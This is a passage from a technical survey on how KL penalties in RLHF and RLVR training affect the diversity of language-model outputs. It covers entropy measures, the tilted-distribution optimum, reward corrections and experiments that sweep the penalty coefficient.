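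Yang, Li and Holtzman sampled 50 responses per prompt from base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, counting models with any instruction tuning or preference training as aligned. The tasks ranged from exam questions to creative stories. The aligned models' branching factors were typically 2 to 5 times lower than the base models'. At the start of responses, the gap was sometimes as large as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one.

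Dividing the branching factor by 2 removes 0.69 nats of entropy per token, and dividing it by 5 removes 1.61. Over a 100-token response, the total loss is 69 to 161 nats. The KL could still be only a few nats if one early choice accounted for most of that loss.

An experiment by Yang, Li and Holtzman supports this possibility. They let the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each response, but had the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a single word wherever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. They conclude that alignment mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's own continuations are already predictable. This evidence is only suggestive, because the intervention also removed the base model's most uncertain choices, which would by itself lower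 the average branching factor.

The branching factor usually fell as responses went on in both base and aligned models, so a low value late in a response is not necessarily an effect of alignment. When Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the opening of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued its own text.

The gap in branching factor between base and aligned models also depends on the task and sampling settings. In the main experiments, the models sampled at a temperature of 1 from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. On science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3.1-8B had a branching factor of 1.35 and its instruction-tuned version had one of 1.31.

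Much of the entropy loss can happen before reinforcement learning starts. In one open training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, a drop of roughly 0.54 nats per token. Further training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it only to 2.17, a drop of roughly 0.08 nats per token. DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, had the same effect as PPO. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, however, DPO had a larger effect than supervised fine-tuning.

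The usual reference in RLHF is the fine-tuned model, so the KL from it doesn't include any loss of variety that fine-tuning had already caused. A policy could match that reference exactly, with a KL of zero, and still write much less varied stories than the base model.

### Where the divergence lies along a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B token by token. They used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by another model. The KL between the two versions' next-token distributions was much higher over the first few tokens of these answers than over later tokens.

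The result shows where the two versions differ on those texts, but it does not give the terms of the chain rule, because the aligned models almost never write the answers along which Qi and colleagues measured the divergence. About 96 per cent of the aligned models' own replies opened with a stock refusal such as "I cannot". In a second experiment, which comes closer to measuring those terms, they fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model further and measured the new model's divergence from the aligned one along the new model's own responses. The divergence was again largest at the first few tokens.

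Other training methods spread the divergence differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding, and finds that the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then falls. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety. It reports that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones, a difference that an average over both kinds of prompt would hide.

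*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two reasoning models trained from it by RLVR, one with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and one with SimpleRL, which is more tightly constrained. The comparison used the trained models' own answers to competition problems. Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions under DAPO and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, although individual responses varied widely.

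To find out whether the few changed positions mattered, the team swapped tokens between the models. In the first test, the base model generated the solution, except that tokens came from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. The second test reversed the roles. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the average number of tokens the swap changed per response.

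| Training method | Who writes | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few per cent of the tokens was enough to give the base model the whole gain from training, or to remove that gain from the trained model. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result and finds that selecting tokens by the change in their log-probability required the fewest replacements. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL.

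Sparse changes can still produce a large KL over the whole response. The Qwen team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2. They left out the least likely tokens too, so summing their figures does not give the sequence KL.

A rough calculation shows how much the total KL could vary. If 2 per cent of the positions in a 1,000-token response each contributed 0.1 nats and the rest contributed nothing, the total would be 2 nats. If 17 per cent of the positions in a 3,600-token response each contributed the same amount, it would be about 61 nats. The lengths are close to those implied by the table for SimpleRL and DAPO, but the 0.1 nats is assumed.

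### Token entropy and the variety of answers

Developers of reasoning models often monitor token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution along sampled responses. It can stay stable while training changes the model's conclusions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and found that, at the end of training, the 20 per cent of positions with the highest entropy still overlapped by more than 86 per cent with the base model's.

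Answer entropy measures variety over kinds of response, counting responses with the same final answer as one kind. To calculate it, one samples many responses to a question, extracts their final answers, and takes the entropy of the answer frequencies. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that some RLVR models had higher token entropy than their base models but lower answer entropy. These models were less certain of each next token on average, but each model's responses to a question agreed more often on the final answer.

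The split between strings and kinds explains how this can happen. Suppose a reference model gives eight equally likely answers to a question, with 100 nats of entropy in the reasoning that leads to each. Training leaves only one of the answers and raises the entropy of the reasoning to 120 nats. Total entropy rises from 102 to 120 nats, so token entropy rises if the length is unchanged, while answer entropy falls from 2.08 nats to zero. The change in answers accounts for only 2.08 nats of the KL, and the rest comes from the new reasoning.

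Token entropy and the entropy of the whole response can also move in opposite directions when length changes. A 500-token response with 0.4 nats per token has 200 nats of entropy, while a 2,000-token response with 0.2 nats per token has 400. Even a very low token entropy therefore leaves room for many answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports a token entropy of 0.065 and an answer entropy of 4.88 for a trained model on one mathematics benchmark. Over 2,000 tokens, 0.065 per token would give a total entropy of 130.

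Some token entropy also comes from words that connect the reasoning but have little to do with its content. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the probability on these words from the rest of the next-token distribution. It contrasts this with semantic entropy, which groups whole answers by meaning and then measures their variety.

Token entropy is still a useful warning sign in some settings. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions of GRPO and found that token entropy closely tracked response diversity. But it was a poor predictor of whether the model could still find a correct answer in 64 attempts, with rank correlations of 0.59 on one set of competition problems, 0.13 on another and −0.19 on programming tasks.

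Wu and colleagues measured the loss of correct answers more directly, by giving base and trained models up to thousands of attempts per question. The model with the most losses was ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model. It failed on 175 questions that its base model had solved at least once, and solved 48 that the base model never solved. Both models solved another 2,388. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, an earlier version of the trained model solved 28 per cent with one attempt, against 4 per cent for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40 per cent and the trained model 30 per cent.

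Even two identical models would solve somewhat different sets of questions by chance, because a question with a success rate near 1/k may or may not be answered correctly in k attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses were more than three times as common.

These losses occurred even though ProRL's training included a KL penalty. The training also reset the reference model periodically, so relating the losses to a KL budget would require measuring the final model's KL from the original base model on those same questions.

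## Which policy the KL penalty selects

A KL budget allows many policies, but for a given reward and penalty coefficient $\beta$, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective. That policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among responses with equal rewards, which is the best argument that the penalty protects variety. When $\beta$ is small, however, slight differences in reward can remove nearly all variety, and training can end with less variety than the optimal policy has.

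### The tilted distribution

The optimum is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute it into the definition of reverse KL. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \log Z_\beta$$

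Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The left-hand side is the penalised objective. On the right, $\log Z_\beta$ is the same for every policy, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$ is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. So the tilted distribution is the only optimum, and raising the objective means reducing the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted distribution.

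For any two responses, $Z_\beta$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their account of lost diversity on this log-ratio formula.

### Equal rewards and the filtered model

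If two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose the task is to name a ginger cat, and a checker accepts only food names. The reference gives "Marmalade" a probability of 50 per cent and "Pumpkin" 12.5 per cent. Both names get the same reward, so "Marmalade" is also four times as likely as "Pumpkin" under the optimal policy.

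With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the accuracy of the optimal policy is

$$\frac{\rho\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-\rho+\rho\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference's accuracy. As $\beta$ falls, this approaches one, and the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on correctness, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the cat example, it says "Marmalade" 80 per cent of the time and "Pumpkin" 20 per cent, and its KL, $\log(1/\rho)$ as before, is 0.47 nats.

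The coefficient $\beta$ doesn't have to be tiny for the optimal policy to be right almost every time. If the reference is right a quarter of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ is right 99.99 per cent of the time, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 changes almost nothing. Dymetman points out that the $\beta$ needed for a given accuracy depends on the starting model. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference is right a tenth of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

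The strongest case for the penalty is that it distinguishes between policies that are always right. Without it, they all have the same expected reward, whether they produce one solution or thousands. The penalty favours the filtered model, which keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers.

But the preference is weak when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference is right a quarter of the time and gives one particular correct solution with probability one in a billion. A policy that always gives that solution has a reverse KL of 20.7 nats, compared with 1.4 for the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.001$, the difference lowers the objective by only 0.019, so this policy would beat one that keeps all the variety but is right only 98 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference would lower the objective by 1.9, more than the reward for a correct answer.

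A policy that keeps the reference's proportions also keeps its imbalances. If the reference uses one method for 99 per cent of its correct proofs and a second for the rest, so does the filtered model. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where the reference favoured one of two equally rewarded modes by a factor of 15 and the trained policy did the same. Lowering $\beta$ does not make the rarer of two equally rewarded answers more likely relative to the other.

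Equal verifiable rewards give a target concentrated on a single high-reward region only if the reference's correct answers are already concentrated there. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude more generally, in the 2026 conference version, that such rewards tend to give concentrated targets. At the optimum, the KL penalty preserves the dominance of some ways of reasoning without adding to it, although *SAGE* (2026) says that KL regularisation can concentrate learning on them.

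### Small differences in reward

Most reward models give graded scores, so two good responses rarely tie. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the optimal policy makes the better response $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other.

The same thing happens if a judge of cat names gives "Pumpkin" a score of 1.0, "Marmalade" 0.9, and the other two names 0. The table shows the optimal policy at several values of $\beta$, with entropy and KL in nats.

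| $\beta$ | Marmalade | Pumpkin | Rusty or Simba | Entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 17% | 19% | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 0.006% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 12% | 88% | almost 0 | 0.38 | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% | almost 0 | 0.002 | 2.08 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has nearly stopped giving the bad names and still gives both good ones. At 0.01, it has dropped one of the good names, which the judge scored only slightly lower than the other. The preference switches from "Marmalade" to "Pumpkin" at $\beta = 0.1/\log 4$, or 0.072, where the reward gap offsets the gap in reference probability. In a similar simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the formula predicted a switch at 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

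If the judge had slightly preferred "Marmalade", the reference's most common name, the policy would have collapsed with a KL of only 0.69 nats instead of 2.08. There is a reason to expect that winners are often common under the reference. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters favour familiar, typical text even among equally good responses. If so, a reward learned from their choices contains a multiple of the reference's log-probability:

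$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality that the developer wants to measure and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, the optimum is now a power distribution with exponent $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. Even a weak bias matters for long responses, because their surprisals can differ by many nats. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is only 1.2, but if one of two equally good responses has a surprisal 20 nats lower, the bias multiplies its odds against the other by a further factor of about 55.

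For a given loss of entropy, power distributions have the lowest reverse KL. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, typicality bias makes a power distribution optimal under the penalised objective, so the KL is at its least useful as a warning of lost variety. The argument doesn't apply to RLVR, because a checker that marks final answers doesn't reward text for being typical.

### Full support does not prevent collapse

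*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* claims in an appendix that the penalised optimum cannot collapse, and the only reason it gives is that the optimum has full support. The same appendix notes that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring actions as the KL coefficient goes to zero, so whether the policy collapses in practice depends on how small the coefficient is.

That paper trains a generator to write flawed reasoning steps and a judge to detect them. Both have a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 and an entropy bonus with the same coefficient. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a penalty $\beta$ combined with an entropy bonus $\eta$:

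$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

With both coefficients at 0.01, the optimum takes the square root of each reference probability, which evens them out, and multiplies it by $e^{50r}$. The generator earns 1 for a flawed step that fools the judge and 0 for one the judge catches. If one flawed step fools the judge 20 percentage points more often than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If one always fools the judge and the other never does, the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, so the optimum's full support makes no practical difference.

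### A reward correction for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. For each batch of samples, the developer sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor, $z$, the good response with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Each response $y$ above it gets

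$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

The less likely a good response is under the reference, the larger its bonus. In the cat example with equal rewards, "Pumpkin" gets an extra $\beta\log 4$, which is only 0.0014 at $\beta = 0.001$, and the optimal policy then gives both food names equally often. The correction cancels the cross-entropy term inside the penalty. This makes $\bar r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the same for every good response, so only the entropy bonus affects how the policy divides probability among them.

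In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, across a range of $\beta$ values. With MARA, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often while still learning the format.

The ordinary runs collapsed further than the log-ratio formula predicts. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which is more likely under the base model, but some settled on 2, and no optimal policy with equal rewards would make 2 more likely than 1. So the training process, and not just the objective, must have caused some of the collapse.

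GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. They added MARA to an algorithm similar to RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The table gives scores from a second reward model not used in training, and three measures of diversity.

| Training | Second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
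|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The results modestly favour MARA. The standard error on the number of distinct kinds is about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's gain over RLOO could be noise, and its outputs varied the least in meaning. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than a strong existing method, while broader measures of structural diversity stayed about the same.

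These results may arise because MARA equalises the probability of individual strings rather than of kinds of response. If one method of solving a problem has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, the corrected optimum uses the first method 99 per cent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. It argues that, with this change, the KL penalty is needed only to keep the policy near the reference, not to prevent collapse.

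### When the model cannot represent the filtered model

The optimum so far is the best of all possible distributions, but a real model can represent only some of them. To reproduce the filtered model, it would need the right probability for every next token:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{c(y_{\le t})}{c(y_{<t})}$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the reference, continuing from that point, reaches a correct answer. The model would have to compute how each possible token changes this chance, which on a hard problem can be nearly as difficult as solving it. It can write out one memorised solution without computing any of this.

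Dymetman argues that this difference causes collapse. When $\beta$ is small, accuracy dominates the objective, and the most accurate policies a model can represent tend to be narrow. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee and illustrates it with two small examples.

In one example, two imperfect policies choose among five possible outputs, three of them correct. The diverse policy follows the filtered model 93 per cent of the time and is wrong otherwise. The narrow policy is right 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. The diverse policy is much closer to the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.07 against 0.54. But the narrow policy scores higher on the objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, because the penalty on its extra 0.78 nats of KL is then smaller than its 5-point gain in accuracy.

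In the other example, a model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model generates a correct sequence about 35 per cent of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. Dymetman trained the policy by exact gradient ascent at different values of $\beta$.

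| $\beta$ | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and gives nearly half its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. Dymetman shows that the same kind of policy can get much closer to the filtered model. For example, the policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model covers the correct sequences far better. But that policy produces a correct sequence only 39 per cent of the time, so few developers would want it.

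The experiment also mixes two causes of collapse. A policy with this short memory can be fully accurate only if it produces at most three different sequences, because each middle token must always go with the same first and last token. Full accuracy therefore requires the drop from nine correct sequences to three, but not the further drop to one. A policy that produced 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions would be as accurate as one that produced only 000, and its KL would be lower. It would therefore score higher on the objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

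A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so it has no such memory limit. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some simple checkers, no model that generates one token at a time can match the filtered model exactly. Those proofs don't show how large the error has to be, and how far large models fall short of representing filtered models on real problems is an open question.

### The "mode-seeking" label

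Many papers blame collapse on reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites a standard textbook for the claim that minimising reverse KL makes a distribution concentrate on a single mode of its target, and concludes that methods that minimise it are prone to collapse. The conference version of *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also calls reverse KL mode-seeking.

The textbook result concerns a restricted family of distributions. If one fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this with a flexible distribution that has a separate probability for each outcome. Minimising either KL then reproduced both peaks, since each reaches zero only when the fitted distribution matches the target.

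The label also conflates two divergences. The penalty measures the KL from the policy to the reference, while training as a whole minimises the KL from the policy to the tilted distribution. If the tilted distribution has only one peak, a policy that matches it exactly also has one peak, so mode-seeking isn't needed to explain the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward objective and finds that the KL penalty only opposes it.

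Swapping the penalty for forward KL does not turn training into the textbook's mode-covering fit either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it changes the optimum to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, slightly above the highest reward when $\beta$ is small, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the reference's proportions unchanged. Unequal rewards have a gentler effect than under reverse KL, but it can still be severe. With "Pumpkin" at 1.0, "Marmalade" at 0.9 and $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum gives "Pumpkin" about 200 times as often as "Marmalade". Under the reverse KL penalty, the ratio would be about $7\times10^{42}$, but either way "Pumpkin" makes up more than 99 per cent of answers.

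The label is more useful when the model can't represent its target. In Dymetman's three-token example, reverse KL concentrated the policy on a few correct sequences, while forward KL spread it over all of them but also produced many errors. So the direction of the KL matters to the extent that a real model is more like the single bell curve than the flexible distribution.

### How training can miss the optimum

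The tilted distribution is the policy that penalised training would produce if it reached its optimum. According to Lambert's lecture, it doesn't apply to runs without a KL term. Even with a penalty, a run may stop long before it reaches the optimum, or end up with less variety than the tilted distribution has.

Stopping training early can preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that under idealised learning dynamics, the log-ratio between any two outcomes changes linearly with time. For example, under natural-gradient ascent (an idealised form of policy-gradient training) with no penalty, each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's average reward. After training for a time $t$, the policy is exactly the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1/t$, so a short run has the same effect as a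 strong penalty.

With a penalty, the term that the reward gap adds to the log-ratio grows towards its final value as

$$\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

For a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the final value is 100, which gives the factor of $10^{43}$. At $t = 100$ it is only 9.5, which gives a factor of about 14,000. The extreme ratios at small $\beta$ are therefore reached only after a very long run, although a ratio of 14,000 to 1 already makes the lower-scoring response very rare.

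Training can also remove variety that the optimum would keep. Dymetman repeated the three-token experiment with a policy conditioned on both earlier tokens, which could therefore represent the filtered model exactly. Gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when $\beta$ was small, but starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), Gai and colleagues (2025) likewise found that RLVR with a KL penalty amplifies the reference's imbalance among correct answers.

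Ordinary gradient ascent can do this even when all correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose the policy assigns each answer its own adjustable score and converts the scores into probabilities, as a language model does for its next token. The gradient for each score is proportional to that answer's current probability, so the score of a common correct answer rises faster than that of a rare one.

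In one example, a question has two correct answers, which the reference gives 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and one wrong answer, which it gives 60 per cent of the time. The penalised optimum keeps the ratio between the two correct answers at 3 to 1. Under exact gradient ascent without a penalty, the ratio rises to 8 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90 per cent, and to 24 to 1 at 99 per cent.

A small penalty corrects this imbalance only slowly. When the ratio is 8 to 1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty lowers the common answer's effective reward by only 0.001 relative to the rare answer's. The imbalance also adds little to the measured KL. At 90 per cent accuracy, the unbalanced policy has a reverse KL of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.55 for an equally accurate policy that keeps the ratio at 3 to 1.

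## Training experiments that vary the strength of the KL penalty

In experiments that vary $\beta$, a stronger penalty usually keeps more variety but lowers accuracy somewhat. Most don't include the KL that each run reached, so they show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a policy loses per nat of KL. One experiment fixed the KL in advance, at 10 or 20 nats, and its policies still became repetitive.

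### A sweep over problems with many correct answers

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark that measures variety among correct answers using problems that each have several solutions. Its five types of problem include colouring a graph, writing Python code and choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording a solution does not count as finding a new one.

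Their diversity score is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem are different solutions:

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that give solution $c$. The score is 0 if all correct responses give the same solution, 0.5 for two equally common solutions and 0.9 for ten. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, this score does not rise whenever the model becomes more accurate.

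Without a KL penalty, RLVR removed almost all of this variety from Qwen2.5-0.5B. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the score averaged 0.004 over the five types of problem. On the Python problems, eight responses to a prompt were at first almost always eight different strings, but by the end of every run all eight were identical. Larger models lost less. The number of extra correct solutions found in eight attempts, beyond the first, fell by 98 to 99 per cent in the model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 42 to 72 per cent in those with 1 and 3 billion.

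The same researchers then penalised the KL from the initial 0.5-billion-parameter model, with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared the penalty with their own method, replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. The table covers two types of problem at the largest coefficient.

| Problem type | Training | Diversity score | pass@8 |
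|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan (ingredients) | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan (ingredients) | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR (algebra) | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR (algebra) | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the initial model had a diversity score of 0.91, and the KL penalty preserved this diversity and gave a slightly higher pass@8 than replay. On MathIR, the penalty kept more diversity than replay but solved only a quarter as many problems. Its diversity score was still low, at 0.099, which is what a model would score if it had two solutions and used one of them for about 95 per cent of its correct answers.

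The formula for the optimal policy may explain why the two results differ. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimum at $\beta = 0.3$ multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by $e^{1/0.3}$, or 28. That is enough for high accuracy if the reference is often right, but a reference that is right once in a thousand attempts would reach only 2.7 per cent accuracy, which gives a pass@8 of about 20 per cent.

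On graph colouring, none of the KL coefficients matched replay's combination of diversity and accuracy. A larger $\beta$ kept more diversity but lowered pass@8, on average over the three problem types for which d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure initial diversity. For this comparison, they report each run's $\beta$ but not the KL it reached.

They also explain why lost solutions seldom return. As a solution becomes rare, training samples it less often, so its expected contribution to the gradient approaches zero. Replay avoids this by training on stored examples, but only for solutions the model has found at least once. A KL penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference.

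### Small coefficients and long training runs

Penalty coefficients in RLVR are often much smaller than 0.3. *AGPO* (2026) tested coefficients $\beta$ of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a training method that learns mainly from wrong answers. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.001 lowered pass@1 by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points on five sets of mathematics problems. Pass@256 fell by at most 0.9 points and never exceeded its value at $\beta = 0$.

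These results provide no evidence that the penalty preserved coverage, but they are a weak test. The coefficients cover a narrow range, and the training method may itself have preserved most of what a penalty could protect. Pass@256 would also not detect the loss of alternative solutions. The comparison again reports $\beta$ but not the KL reached.

Long training runs can end in a sudden loss of accuracy, with or without a KL penalty. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with several RLVR algorithms. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose and then dropped abruptly under every standard recipe, including GRPO with a KL penalty. The penalty also made little difference to the headline scores. Under GRPO, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3 per cent on the 2026 AIME with or without the penalty, and the penalty raised its MATH500 score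 from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The main results don't include the coefficient or the KL reached, so we can't tell from them whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the drop.

Huang, Xu and Li attribute the drop to a loss of strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training tends to reinforce together. As evidence, they report that the gradients of different responses became more alike before accuracy fell in runs both with and without the KL penalty.

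They also prove that a KL penalty cannot always keep several strategies alive. Suppose that the best strategy earns an average reward higher than the second best by $\Delta$. If $\Delta/\beta$ is large enough, the penalised optimum gives the best strategy a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$, for any small $\varepsilon$. For reverse KL, the tilted distribution gives a sufficient threshold:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \ge \log\left(\frac{1-\nu_1}{\nu_1}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

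where $\nu_1$ is the best strategy's share under the reference. If that share is a quarter, a ratio of 5.7 is enough to raise it to 99 per cent. At $\beta = 0.001$, this requires a reward gap of only 0.006. At $\beta = 0.3$ it would require a gap of 1.7, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that each strategy's average reward is fixed. Suppose two strategies are equally common under the reference, and one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. With fixed averages and $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum favours the first by a factor of $e^{100}$. But the optimum over individual responses removes the wrong answers from both strategies and leaves them in a ratio of 9 to 8. The theorem is therefore most relevant when training can shift probability between strategies more easily than it can correct the errors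 within them.

In runs without a penalty, entropy usually falls early. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models with $\beta = 0$. Over the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula fitted the relationship closely:

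$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

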